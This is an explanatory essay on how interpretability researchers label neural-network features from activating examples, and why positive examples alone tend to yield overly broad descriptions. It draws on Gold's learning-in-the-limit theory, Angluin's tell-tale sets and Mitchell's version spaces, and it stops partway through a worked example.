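# What positive examples alone can tell us about a feature in a neural network

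## Features, activating examples and descriptions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Much of the work is labelling these parts. Researchers pick one, collect inputs to which it responds strongly, and look for a phrase that describes what those inputs have in common, such as "legal language" or "names of rivers". A modern network has far too many parts for people to label by hand, so researchers now often have a language model write the phrase.

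A collection of activating examples contains only inputs that produced a response, so it doesn't show where the responses stop. Whether positive examples alone can identify the right description is an old problem in learning theory, and the answer depends heavily on which descriptions are candidates.

### From activations to sets of inputs

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output. Each neuron produces one of these numbers, called its activation, which depends on the input, so a neuron is a function from inputs to numbers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats any unit that yields a single number the same way, including weighted sums of neurons, which researchers call directions. For the purpose of labelling, all of these are features.

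Many of the features that researchers now label come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the internal state of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, writes the reconstruction as ĥ = b + Dz, where ĥ approximates the original state, b is a constant, D holds the dictionary of directions, and z lists how much of each direction to add. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and a z that is almost all zeros. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) used SAEs with up to hundreds of thousands of features, fewer than 60 of them nonzero at a time. Researchers use SAEs because single neurons are often polysemantic,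 meaning that they activate on several unrelated kinds of input, and SAE features seem to be polysemantic less often.

A phrase like "pets" includes some inputs and excludes others, whereas a feature gives each input a number. To compare the two, researchers choose a threshold and count the feature as active on every input whose activation is above it. Oikarinen and colleagues count a fixed share of inputs as active, for instance the 5% with the highest activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) likewise characterises a neuron by the set of text segments that give it large activations. For SAE features, the obvious threshold is zero.

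The threshold discards information about how strongly a feature activates. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loss is small for SAE features, because each one activates on less than 0.01% of contexts, so most of the variation is between zero and nonzero activation. The loss is larger for ordinary neurons, and Oikarinen and colleagues found it hard to choose one threshold that suits them all. The threshold also affects which descriptions are correct, because raising it shrinks the set of activating inputs, and a phrase that fitted the feature exactly may then cover too much.

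A description is a claim about which inputs activate the feature, so it also defines a set, the inputs it covers. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) takes this reading strictly and tests whether a neuron activates on "all and only" the texts that refer to a given concept. A description fails this test if it misses inputs that activate the feature (too narrow), covers inputs that don't (too broad), or both.

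### The labelling procedure

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the automated procedure on which later work builds. They used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out the steps:

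1. Run a corpus through the model. Bills and colleagues took 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).
2. Record the activation of every neuron at every token.
3. For each neuron, keep the five excerpts that contain its highest activations.
4. Show these five to the explainer, the language model that writes descriptions, with the activation beside each token. The explainer returns a short description.

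The explainer thus sees five excerpts out of 60,000, selected by the neuron's activations. A language model acting as scorer then uses the description to predict activations on other text, and the description's score measures how well these predictions match the real activations. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reported results for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. According to the paper's credits, contributor Leo Gao "first noticed explanations were overly broad", so the problem was already known when the paper came out.

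Paulo and colleagues applied the method to millions of SAE features. They collected activations over 10 million tokens and showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens marked. With this setup, a million descriptions cost about $200. One feature activated in excerpts such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the explainer's description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". The excerpts fit "going back" equally well, so they don't show whether the feature also activates on "moved forward".

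The explainer's description depends on which activating excerpts it sees. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest ones, they got concise, specific descriptions that failed on weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole range of activation gave better coverage but sometimes led to descriptions too broad to be informative. Researchers now often mix the two. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer receives up to ten of the strongest excerpts and five from each quarter of the nonzero range. Although the number and variety of examples have grown since 2023, the explainer in this setup still sees only activating ones. Excerpts on which the feature is inactive appear only later, when a scorer tests the finished description.

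### Labelling as a learning problem

The inputs that activate the feature form an unknown set. The explainer receives some members of this set, the positive examples, and guesses the whole set from them. The guess has to come from a description language, which is the set of all descriptions that the method allows. Learning theorists call this the hypothesis class.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the parallel explicit and call labelling the inverse of machine learning. In ordinary training, engineers have a human concept and search for a network that matches it. In labelling, they have a piece of network and search for a concept. Yan and colleagues then borrow a standard guarantee. Suppose the description language C is finite and someone measures how well each description agrees with the feature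 on n randomly drawn inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every description in C lies within

√( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true accuracy. With 10,000 descriptions, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 2.5 percentage points.

The guarantee of Yan and colleagues applies to methods that check each candidate description against a random sample, which includes active and inactive inputs in their natural proportions. It does not cover an explainer that reads the top five excerpts, because the labelling procedure selects those by activation. If every example is active, a description's accuracy on the examples is the share of them it covers, so "any text whatsoever" scores 100%.

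### Why a cat refutes "dog" and nothing refutes "animal"

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A feature that activates on pets is active on the first three and inactive on the rest. Three candidate descriptions are "dog", "pet" and "animal". A description's recall is the share of activating inputs that it covers, and its precision is the share of the inputs it covers that activate the feature.

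| Description | Pictures covered | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |

Of the candidate descriptions, only "pet" fits all six pictures. The labelling procedure, however, would leave out the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. The cat picture would still rule out "dog", because the feature activates on it, but "pet" and "animal" would both fit all the remaining pictures. Adding more pets wouldn't distinguish the two descriptions. Everything that activates this feature is a pet, and every pet is an animal, so "animal" fits every possible positive example.

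The same holds for any feature. If a description misses some activating inputs, any one of them can expose the mistake. If it covers all the activating inputs and others too, only an input that it covers but that doesn't activate the feature can expose the mistake, and positive examples never include such an input. A description can also be both too narrow and too broad. "Brown animal" misses white cats and covers brown bears, and a white cat refutes it. The explainer may then widen it to "animal", which removes the only fault that positive examples could reveal.

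*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) describes these cases as relations between a hypothesis and a hidden rule, an analysis it credits to the psychologists Klayman and Ha (1987). Its experiment looks at the opposite error. A language model sees three vertebrates and has to discover that the rule is "animal". It may propose further items and learn whether they fit. The model's first hypothesis is usually too narrow, and it can discover this only by testing an item outside that hypothesis. Models that mostly proposed items inside their current hypothesis solved fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78 across 12 models). Unlike the models in this game, an explainer in the standard procedure can't choose which items to test. It receives only items that fit the rule, so more examples can correct a hypothesis that is too narrow but not one that is too broad.

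In text, activating examples also contain some negative evidence. A feature has an activation at every token, so an excerpt that activates it also contains many tokens where it is inactive. If the feature activates on "dog" but not on "pigeon" in "The dog barked at a pigeon", that counts against the description "animal", and the markings give the explainer this evidence. But the procedure picks excerpts for their highest activation, so they include such evidence only by chance. Many of the inactive tokens will be words like "the" and "at", which every serious candidate description already excludes.

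Real features show the same pattern. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI discussed one that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An excerpt with "won't stop" refutes the description "'stop' after 'don't'", but no activating excerpt refutes the overly broad description "stop". *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, described as web development instructions. Texts generated to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responded to a much more specific topic, the programming language Dart. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) finds that automatic descriptions of SAE features tend to be overly broad.

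### Negative evidence

A negative example is an input on which the feature does not activate. Most negative examples are of little use for choosing between descriptions. For example, the pets feature is inactive on a photograph of a bridge, but "dog", "pet" and "animal" all exclude bridges. A photograph of a wolf is more useful because it resembles the positive examples and "animal" covers it, so the feature's inactivity is evidence against "animal". Such an input is a close negative, a term adapted from the "close negative sentences" that Ma and colleagues find by searching for similar text. Other writers call these inputs hard negatives, near misses or contrastive examples. Because an SAE feature activates so rarely, a random input will almost always be unrelated to the positive examples, and EleutherAI therefore calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision. *Massive Activations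 Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses harder tests, with excerpts on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction in the dictionary is active.

Researchers can also create a counterfactual pair, an input and a minimally edited copy, and measure the feature's activation on both. For example, they could change "cat" to "lynx" in "the cat slept on the sofa". If the activation disappears, the changed word made the difference, and "animal" is the wrong description. If the activation persists, "pet" is a doubtful description, and the feature may be tracking something about sofas and homes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applies looser edits of this sort to features that supposedly detect reasoning. A language model paraphrases reasoning text that activates the feature, keeping the meaning but changing the wording. If the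 paraphrase no longer activates the feature, "reasoning" was too broad a description.

Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a description weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and moderately supported if it makes correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples. For stronger support, they ask for hard negatives and counterexamples.

But positive examples are sometimes enough. If "animal" is not a candidate description, a dog and a cat are enough to identify "pet". They are also enough if "animal" is a candidate but the explainer is told to prefer the narrowest description that fits. Both remedies depend on which descriptions the language can express, and natural language can express a great many. We therefore need to know when we can do without negative evidence, and what can replace it when we can't.

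## Which descriptions can be identified from positive examples in the limit

The computer scientist E. Mark Gold published a mathematical model of learning from examples in 1967. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) traces the model to the puzzle of how children learn a grammar when they hear many correct sentences but rarely get feedback on their own incorrect ones. An explainer that reads only activating excerpts similarly has to work from positive examples.

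Gold's successors call any set of strings a "language". Their proofs don't depend on the strings being sentences, so the results also hold for the set of inputs that a description covers. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the first forty years of this work.

### Gold's model

The learner knows a class of sets, one of which is the target, but doesn't know which one. It receives an endless stream of members of the target, in any order and with any number of repetitions. Every member appears at least once, and nothing outside the target ever appears. Gold called such a stream a text. After each example, the learner guesses a set. It identifies the target in the limit if it changes its guess only finitely many times and settles on the target. For labelling, the class is the description language, and the text is a stream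 of positive examples.

A learner identifies a class if it succeeds on every set in the class and on every text for that set. A single set is trivial to learn, because a learner that always answers "pet" identifies "pet" without looking at any examples. The difficulty is getting the same learner to answer "dog" when the target is "dog".

Gold did not require the learner to know when it has succeeded. Suppose a feature activates on a finite list of words, and the learner always guesses the list of words it has seen so far. Once every word has appeared, the guess is right and stays right, but the learner can't know this, since a new word might still appear. Identification in the limit is therefore a very lenient standard. The learner gets unlimited examples, has no deadline, and never has to confirm that its guess is right. A class that can't be identified even under these conditions can't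 meet any stricter standard.

Real explainers work from a collection of the strongest excerpts, which isn't a text in Gold's sense because it may never include inputs that activate the feature only weakly. This puts them at a disadvantage to Gold's learner, but the inactive tokens inside an excerpt give them a little negative evidence, which a text never contains.

### A stream that keeps the learner changing its mind

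No learner can identify the following class of descriptions from texts: "whole number below 10", "whole number below 100", "whole number below 1,000" and so on without end, together with "any whole number". Each bounded description covers everything the previous one covers and more, and "any whole number" is the union of them all.

Two obvious strategies fail. A cautious learner guesses the lowest bound that fits the examples, so if the target is "any whole number", it keeps raising the bound forever. A bold learner switches to "any whole number" after seeing, for example, fifty different numbers. If the target is "whole number below 100", that guess is wrong, and no further example will contradict it. Gold's argument shows that every other strategy also fails for at least one target.

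Write the sets as L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ …, each strictly larger than the one before, and let L∞ be their union. Take any learner that identifies every Lₙ. The following stream makes it fail on L∞:

1. Show members of L₁ until the learner names L₁. It must do so eventually, because the stream might go on forever as a text for L₁, and the learner identifies L₁.
2. Everything shown so far also belongs to L₂. Go on with members of L₂ until the learner names L₂, which it must do for the same reason.
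3. Continue in this way with L₃, L₄ and all the rest.
4. Begin each stage with the smallest number in the current set that has not yet appeared. (For sets of other things, fix a list of all the members of L∞ and use the order of the list.)

Step 4 guarantees that every member of L∞ eventually appears, so the whole stream is a text for L∞. But the learner names L₁, later L₂, then L₃, and so on forever. None of these is L∞, so the learner never settles on the target.

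The argument applies to any learner, however intelligent or computationally powerful. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, apply the same kind of argument to arithmetic progressions, where the chain consists of "integers from 0 upwards", "integers from −1 upwards" and so on, and the union is the set of all integers. In Gold's best-known version, a class cannot be identified if it contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. Such a class always contains a chain whose sets hold the first member of the infinite set, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. Many familiar classes of formal languages have this property, including the regular languages (those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise), so the result rules out most of the classes that computer scientists cared about.

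The problem remains even when examples are drawn at random rather than arranged to mislead the learner. Charikar and colleagues prove that if a class isn't identifiable in the limit, then for every learner there is a target, and a probability distribution over its members, for which the learner fails with probability at least one half on an endless stream of random draws. This result applies to learners that have no prior information about the distribution.

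### What labelled examples change

Gold also considered a stream in which every possible input appears, each with a label that gives its membership in the target. This is an informant. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, state Gold's result for it in one line: every countable class is identifiable. (A class is countable if one can number its sets 1, 2, 3 and so on.)

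The learner puts the descriptions in a numbered list and always names the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong description ahead of the target differs from it on at least one input, and when that input eventually arrives, its label rules the description out. Only finitely many descriptions come before the target, so after finitely many eliminations the learner names the target and never changes its answer.

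With a text, the same method can get stuck. If "any whole number" comes before "whole number below 100" in the list, the learner never moves past "any whole number".

Every English description is a finite string of characters, so there are only countably many of them. If at least one correctly describes the feature, a learner can identify a correct description in the limit from labelled examples.

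Whether negative examples help depends on where they fall. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) studies a learner whose negative examples all lie outside some larger set that contains the target, so the region between the target and the edge of the larger set stays unlabelled. It proves that such negatives don't enlarge the range of identifiable classes. For a pets feature, this would be like learning that it is inactive on bridges and spreadsheets but never learning whether it is active on wolves.

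### Tell-tale sets

Gold's theorem left open exactly which classes are identifiable from a text. Dana Angluin answered this in 1980. A tell-tale set for a description is a finite set of inputs it covers that no strictly smaller description in the class also covers. In symbols, T is a tell-tale of L if T is a finite subset of L and the class contains no L′ with

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

Angluin's theorem is that a class is identifiable from texts if and only if every set in it has a tell-tale.

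In the class "dog", "pet" and "animal", a single cat is a tell-tale for "pet", because the only smaller description, "dog", doesn't cover it. A bear is a tell-tale for "animal". The class is therefore identifiable, even though seeing pets never rules out "animal", because the learner can wait to name "animal" until it has seen an animal that is not a pet. "Any whole number" has no tell-tale in a class that also contains "whole number below n" for every n, because any finite set of whole numbers lies below some n.

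The general learner applies the same principle to a numbered list of descriptions. It always names the first one that covers every example so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. A wrong description may come before the target in the list. If it misses some member of the target, that member will eventually appear and rule it out. If it covers the whole target and more, its tell-tale can't lie entirely inside the target, because the target would then be a strictly smaller set that contains the tell-tale. So some part of the tell-tale never appears, and the learner never names that description. With an informant, negative examples would rule it out instead.

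Lange and colleagues explain why the condition is also necessary, using an observation by Lenore and Manuel Blum. If a learner identifies L, some finite run of examples from L must bring it to a guess that no further examples from L can change. Otherwise, one could present every member of L while repeatedly adding examples that change the guess, and the learner would never settle. The examples in this finite run form a tell-tale for L. If a proper subset of L in the class contained them all, a stream could begin with the run and continue with only members of that subset. Those members also belong to L, so the learner would keep guessing L and never identify the subset.

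Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) turn the principle into a score in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*. Their privacy-preserving algorithm penalises a candidate for each example it misses, and also if its tell-tale has not yet appeared. A description's recall on activating excerpts corresponds only to the penalty for missed examples.

#### Finding the tell-tales

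So far the learner could be any function. For a learner that runs on a computer, tell-tales must exist and a program must be able to find them. *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* (2026) gives the usual statement of Angluin's theorem for this case. The theorem applies to classes for which a program can decide whether a given string belongs to a given set. For such a class, a computable learner exists if and only if some program can take the index of any set in the class and list the members of a tell-tale for that set.

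The program doesn't have to indicate when its list is complete, because the learner can work with the part listed so far. The learner may name a description that is too broad because the examples include every member listed so far, then withdraw it when the program lists another member that hasn't appeared in the examples. Since the tell-tale is finite, these errors eventually stop.

If the program does signal that it has finished, the learner can wait for the full tell-tale and avoid naming anything too broad, even temporarily. Lange and Zeugmann used the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop, to build an identifiable class for which no computable learner can always avoid descriptions that are too broad on its way to the right one. For each program k, their class contains an infinite set of strings. If program k stops when run on its own number,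 the class also contains some finite parts of that set, whose size depends on how long the program ran. A learner that never named the infinite set too early could be used to decide whether program k stops, which no algorithm can do in general.

Lange and colleagues also report that the mere existence of tell-tales is enough for a computable learner if it may keep switching forever between different names for the correct set. This looser requirement suits descriptions in ordinary language, because someone who wants to know what a feature responds to loses nothing if the answer alternates between "pets" and "animals that people keep as companions".

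### Classes that satisfy the condition

Checking every description for a tell-tale is laborious, so learning theorists look for simpler properties that guarantee one exists. Angluin's property was finite thickness, which means that each input belongs to only finitely many sets in the class. The first example then leaves only finitely many candidates, so every description has a tell-tale. It consists of any one input that the description covers and, for each strictly smaller candidate that also covers this input, one more input that the description covers and the smaller candidate misses.

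Every finite class is therefore identifiable, but this doesn't guarantee when the learner will reach the correct description. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with two candidates, "any string" and "any string of even length". The learner should guess even length until an odd-length string appears. If the target is "any string", the first odd-length string can appear arbitrarily late in the stream, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

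Pattern languages are the classic example of an infinite class with finite thickness. A pattern is a string of fixed characters and variables, such as "x and x". It covers every string made by replacing each variable with non-empty text, using the same text wherever that variable occurs. For example, "x and x" covers "more and more" and "again and again" but not "salt and pepper". Because replacements are never empty, a pattern is never longer than the strings it covers. "More and more" has 13 characters, so only patterns of at most 13 symbols can cover it, and there are finitely many of those if we count patterns that differ only in their variable names as the same. The same holds for any string, so positive examples are enough to identify any pattern in the limit.

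The result depends on a detail of the definition. If a variable may also stand for nothing, a pattern can contain any number of extra variables and still cover "more and more", so finite thickness is lost. Whether this larger class was learnable remained open for many years, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that it isn't for several alphabet sizes. A seemingly small change to a description language can therefore determine whether it meets Angluin's condition. *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* continues the work on variants over a two-letter alphabet, which are difficult because a word doesn't show which part of it came from which variable.

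A more general property is finite elasticity, which Wright (1989), in *Identification of Unions of Languages Drawn from an Identifiable Class*, introduced. Kanazawa, in *A Note on Language Classes with Finite Elasticity*, defines it through its opposite. A class has infinite elasticity if there are endless sequences of inputs s₀, s₁, s₂, … and sets L₀, L₁, L₂, … in the class such that, for every n,

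sₙ ∉ Lₙ and {s₀, …, sₙ} ⊆ Lₙ₊₁.

In words, each description covers all the earlier inputs, the next input refutes it, and another description is always available to take its place. In a class with finite elasticity, every such sequence of refutations comes to an end. (Wright's original definition contained an error. Motoki, Shinohara and Wright (1991), in *The Correct Definition of Finite Elasticity*, tell how Motoki found a counterexample and Shinohara a definition that repaired the proof.)

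Finite thickness implies finite elasticity. If a program can decide membership in the sets of a class, finite elasticity implies that the class is identifiable. Neither implication works in reverse. The class of all finite word lists is identifiable, but it has infinite elasticity because a list can always grow by one more word.

### Lists, unions and exceptions

These theorems concern sets in general. Their consequences for descriptions of features are inferences from the theorems, not published results about neural networks.

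Suppose a feature activates on surnames, which we can treat as an infinite category because people can always coin new ones. If the description language contains only finite lists of words, such as "Smith, Jones or Patel", it is identifiable even though there are infinitely many lists, because each list is its own tell-tale. Adding the single description "any surname" makes the language unidentifiable. Every finite sample of surnames is also a list in the language, so "any surname" has no tell-tale. English contains all the finite lists and many open categories, so English as a whole is not identifiable from positive examples.

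Limiting the length of lists solves this problem. If no list may have more than 20 surnames, any 21 different surnames are a tell-tale for "any surname". An instruction to write a short description has a similar effect, to the extent that it rules out lists. But in the procedure of Bills and colleagues, the explainer is given only five excerpts. If these contain five different surnames, "any surname" is a justified conclusion only if the description language allows no list of more than four. Concluding "any surname" from five surnames therefore assumes such a limit, even if nobody has stated it.

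#### Unions

A list of words is a union of one-word descriptions. Polysemantic features require unions of broader descriptions, such as "phrases of the form 'x and x', or titles followed by a name". Wright's main theorem is that if a class has finite elasticity, so does the class of all unions of at most k of its members, for any fixed k. Kanazawa gives a short proof, which relies on showing that an endless sequence of refuted unions would have to contain an endless sequence of refuted descriptions in the original class. Pattern languages have finite elasticity, so unions of up to three patterns, or up to thirty, are still identifiable from positive examples. A polysemantic feature may therefore be identifiable in principle, provided that each of its meanings is simple and someone can set a limit on their number beforehand.

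Both conditions matter. Without a maximum number of descriptions in a union, the explainer can add another "or" whenever an example doesn't fit. In an example from Lange and colleagues, the available descriptions are "any string" and each individual string. Unions of up to k of these descriptions are identifiable for any fixed k. If a union can combine any finite number of them, the possible unions include every finite set of strings and the infinite set of all strings, and Gold proved that such a class can't be identified from positive examples.

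Even if a class of descriptions is identifiable, the class of unions of two of its descriptions may not be. For example, the class containing "even number", "odd number" and, for each n, "whole number from 0 to n" is identifiable because each description has a tell-tale. The number 2 is a tell-tale for the even numbers, 1 for the odd numbers, and the whole set for each finite range. But the union "even or odd" covers every whole number, and the finite ranges form an increasing chain whose union is that same set, so the class of two-part unions is not identifiable.

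Even where a learner can identify a union, it may not be able to separate the parts. *Learning Languages in a Union* distinguishes learners that only have to name the combined set from learners that have to name each set in it. A feature that responds to pets for one reason and to dogs for another covers the same inputs as a feature that responds to pets for a single reason. A learner that is told only whether each input activates the feature cannot distinguish the two, however many positive or negative examples it gets.

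#### Exceptions

An SAE feature may also fail to fire on some inputs it would be expected to cover because another feature fires on them instead. This is called feature absorption, and it leaves the first feature with a description like "any surname except Smith". The class made up of "any surname" and, for each surname s, "any surname except s" isn't identifiable, as Charikar and colleagues show using integers in place of surnames. Any finite sample of surnames leaves out some surname s and so also fits "any surname except s", which means that "any surname" has no tell-tale.

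Their stream goes through the list of surnames, omitting one until the learner names it as the exception. The stream then shows the first surname on the list that hasn't yet appeared and continues, omitting another until the learner names that one, and so on. Every surname eventually appears, so the target is "any surname", but the learner names a false exception infinitely often.

If "any surname" is removed from the class, the remaining descriptions are identifiable. None of the remaining sets contains another, so the learner can't overgeneralise. It goes through a fixed list of surnames and guesses that the exception is the first one that hasn't yet appeared in the examples. Every surname listed before the true exception eventually appears, and the exception never does, so the guess settles on it. The class is therefore learnable only if the learner may assume that there is an exception.

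The assumption that every example is correct matters a great deal here. Li and colleagues show that this smaller class fails too if the stream may contain a single wrong example. A list of all the surnames, Smith included, is then a possible stream for every target in the class, with the exception itself as the one error. For a feature, the wrong example could be an activation barely above the threshold. (The same class survives any finite number of errors if the learner instead receives unordered pairs of one positive and one negative example.)

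Among these failures, mistaking a list for a broader category is much more worrying than missing a single exception. If the truth is "any surname except Smith", a learner that outputs "any surname" has nearly perfect precision, unless Smith makes up a large share of the surnames in the data. If the truth is a list of five surnames, the same output is almost entirely wrong. Gold's criterion counts both as failures because it requires the exact set. When a description language fails Angluin's condition, it therefore helps to know how far the too-broad description can be from the truth.

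### Weaker goals

Charikar and colleagues relax the task by letting the learner make a fixed number of guesses at once. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guesses always include the target. If the class contains "any surname" and every version of it with one exception, two guesses are enough. One is always "any surname", and the other is "any surname except s", where s is the first surname that hasn't appeared yet. If the class allows up to k exceptions, the learner needs k + 1 guesses.

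Their main theorem is that k guesses are enough if and only if the class splits into k classes that are each identifiable with a single guess. The surname lists together with "any surname" split into two such classes, one containing all the lists and the other only "any surname", so a learner can keep one guess from each. For some countable classes, no finite k is enough.

Charikar and colleagues point out that in ordinary classification, where the data are labelled, a list of k guesses adds nothing. The learner can collect more labelled data and keep whichever guess makes the fewest errors. With positive examples alone, the learner can't rule out "any surname" this way, because it will make no errors however many surnames the learner collects. But with a short list of guesses, a researcher knows where to look for negative evidence. To choose between "any surname" and "any surname except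 Smith", the researcher only needs to run the network on "Smith".

#### Producing new examples

Kleinberg and Mullainathan change the task more radically. Their learner only has to produce new members of the target, without ever naming it. From some point on, every string it outputs must belong to the target and must not have appeared before. They prove that this is possible for every countable class of infinite sets, including classes that no learner can identify, such as the class containing "any surname" and every "any surname except X".

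Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, show how easy it can be to generate new members of a target without identifying it. Their class consists of "any integer" and, for every i, "integers from i upwards", so it contains the chain that no learner can identify. At each step, the learner outputs a number larger than all the examples so far. This number belongs to the target whether the target is "any integer" or "integers from i upwards". The learner is therefore right from the first step, though it never finds out whether the target has a smallest member or what that member is.

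In general, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method keeps a sequence of candidates that fit the examples and refines the sequence as more examples arrive. Early on, the learner may output strings outside the target. It stops doing so by drawing from ever smaller parts of what remains, so it may end up producing strings from only a small part of the target.

One way to check a description is to have a language model write new texts that fit it and see whether they activate the feature. If none of them do, the description is probably wrong. If all of them do, it may still be too narrow or too broad. Suppose the feature responds to pets. Texts about dogs will activate it every time, though "dog" is too narrow. "Animal" is too broad, but a model asked to write about animals may well write mostly about dogs and cats, which also activate the feature. It is therefore possible to produce activating text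 reliably without ever finding the right description.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner can eventually produce all the unseen members of the target, and nothing else, if and only if the class is identifiable. The task is strictly easier if the learner may miss finitely many members. In the surname class with single exceptions, for example, a learner can produce every unseen surname except the first one on its list that hasn't appeared. It will eventually make no false claims and miss at most one name. But no learner can achieve even this relaxed goal for the regular languages. A companion paper, *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), shows that negative examples make full coverage possible for every countable class.

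### If the inputs are finite

Gold's impossibility proof requires an infinite set, but a language model can receive only finitely many inputs because it has a fixed vocabulary and reads texts up to some maximum length. Any set of these inputs is finite and can serve as its own tell-tale, so every description language satisfies Angluin's condition. Strictly speaking, then, positive examples are enough to identify any description of any feature.

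The objection is correct, but a tell-tale as large as the set itself has no practical use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible excerpts of 32 tokens, the length that Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer. Their whole collection came from 10 million tokens. If a learner has to see nearly every positive example before its description is right, it has learned nothing it can apply to a new input, which was the purpose of the description.

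If there are N surnames in the world, with N much larger than 20, the classes above need the following numbers of different surnames in the worst case:

| Description language | Identifiable if surnames are infinite | Surnames needed if there are N |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of up to 20 surnames, and "any surname" | yes | 21 |
| Lists of any length, and "any surname" | no | N |
| "Any surname", and "any surname except s" for each s | no | N |
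| Only "any surname except s" for each s | yes | N − 1 |

In the two classes that aren't identifiable in the infinite case, the learner has to see every surname before it can safely conclude that the feature responds to all of them. The infinite theorem is thus a fair guide to what happens when N is finite but large. The class in the last row is identifiable and its tell-tales are tiny, but the learner may still have to see every surname except one, because until then at least two candidates fit everything it has seen. A tell-tale protects against descriptions that are too broad, but it doesn't help the learner rule out other wrong descriptions any sooner.

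## How positive and negative examples narrow the set of possible descriptions

Gold's learner names one description after each example. It doesn't report which others fit equally well, so its latest guess doesn't show how many descriptions are still possible. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, proposed keeping track of the version space, which is the set of all descriptions in the language that agree with the examples seen so far. Each new example removes the descriptions it contradicts. If the language contains a correct description and only one description is left, that one must be correct, and the learner can stop.

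Mitchell's algorithm finds every description that fits the examples without undoing an earlier choice. He discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy, and developed the theory further in *Generalization as Search* (1982).

### Two boundaries

A large language has too many descriptions to list, but the learner doesn't need to list them because they can be partly ordered by generality. One description is more general than another if it covers everything the other covers and more. "Animal" is more general than "pet", but neither "pet" nor "brown animal" is more general than the other. This order depends only on what the descriptions cover, so the learner can use it before knowing anything about the feature.

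The learner stores only the two boundaries of the version space. The specific boundary, S, holds the narrowest descriptions that fit the examples, and the general boundary, G, holds the broadest. The chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* in Mitchell's 1997 textbook proves that the version space consists of the members of S and G and every description between them. A description between them covers all the positive examples because it is at least as general as some member of S, and it excludes all the negative ones because it is no more general than some member of G.

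The candidate-elimination algorithm updates the boundaries after each example:

1. Start with S containing only the description that covers nothing, and G containing only the description that covers everything.
2. After a positive example, delete from G any description that doesn't cover it. Broaden any description in S that doesn't cover it, by as little as possible and without going beyond G.
3. After a negative example, delete from S any description that covers it. Narrow any description in G that covers it, by as little as possible and without excluding what S covers.
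4. Stop when S and G hold the same single description. If they become empty, no description in the language fits the examples.

When there are several smallest changes, the boundary keeps all the resulting descriptions except any that another description on the boundary makes redundant.

Positive examples therefore make S more general. Positive examples alone can't make G more specific, because "everything" covers all of them and step 2 leaves it in place. Only a negative example can replace "everything" with narrower descriptions. A later positive example can then remove any of those that don't cover it.

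### An example with 256 descriptions

Suppose the inputs are sentences like "The old dog slept indoors", with three choices for each word after "the":

- old, young or small
- dog, cat or horse
- slept, ate or played
- indoors, outside or nearby

There are 3⁴ = 81 such sentences. A description either requires a particular word in a position or leaves the position free, which gives four options per position and 4⁴ = 256 descriptions. This count excludes the description that covers nothing, which is where S starts. The learner has to discover that the feature activates on sentences that contain both "dog" and "indoors".

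The first positive example is "The old dog slept indoors". A description that fits it must either require the word in each position or allow any word there, so 2⁴ = 16 descriptions remain. The narrowest requires all four words, and the broadest is still "any sentence".

The second positive example, "The small dog ate indoors", differs from the first in two words, so it rules out every description that requires "old" or "slept". Four descriptions remain: "dog and indoors", "dog", "indoors" and "any sentence".

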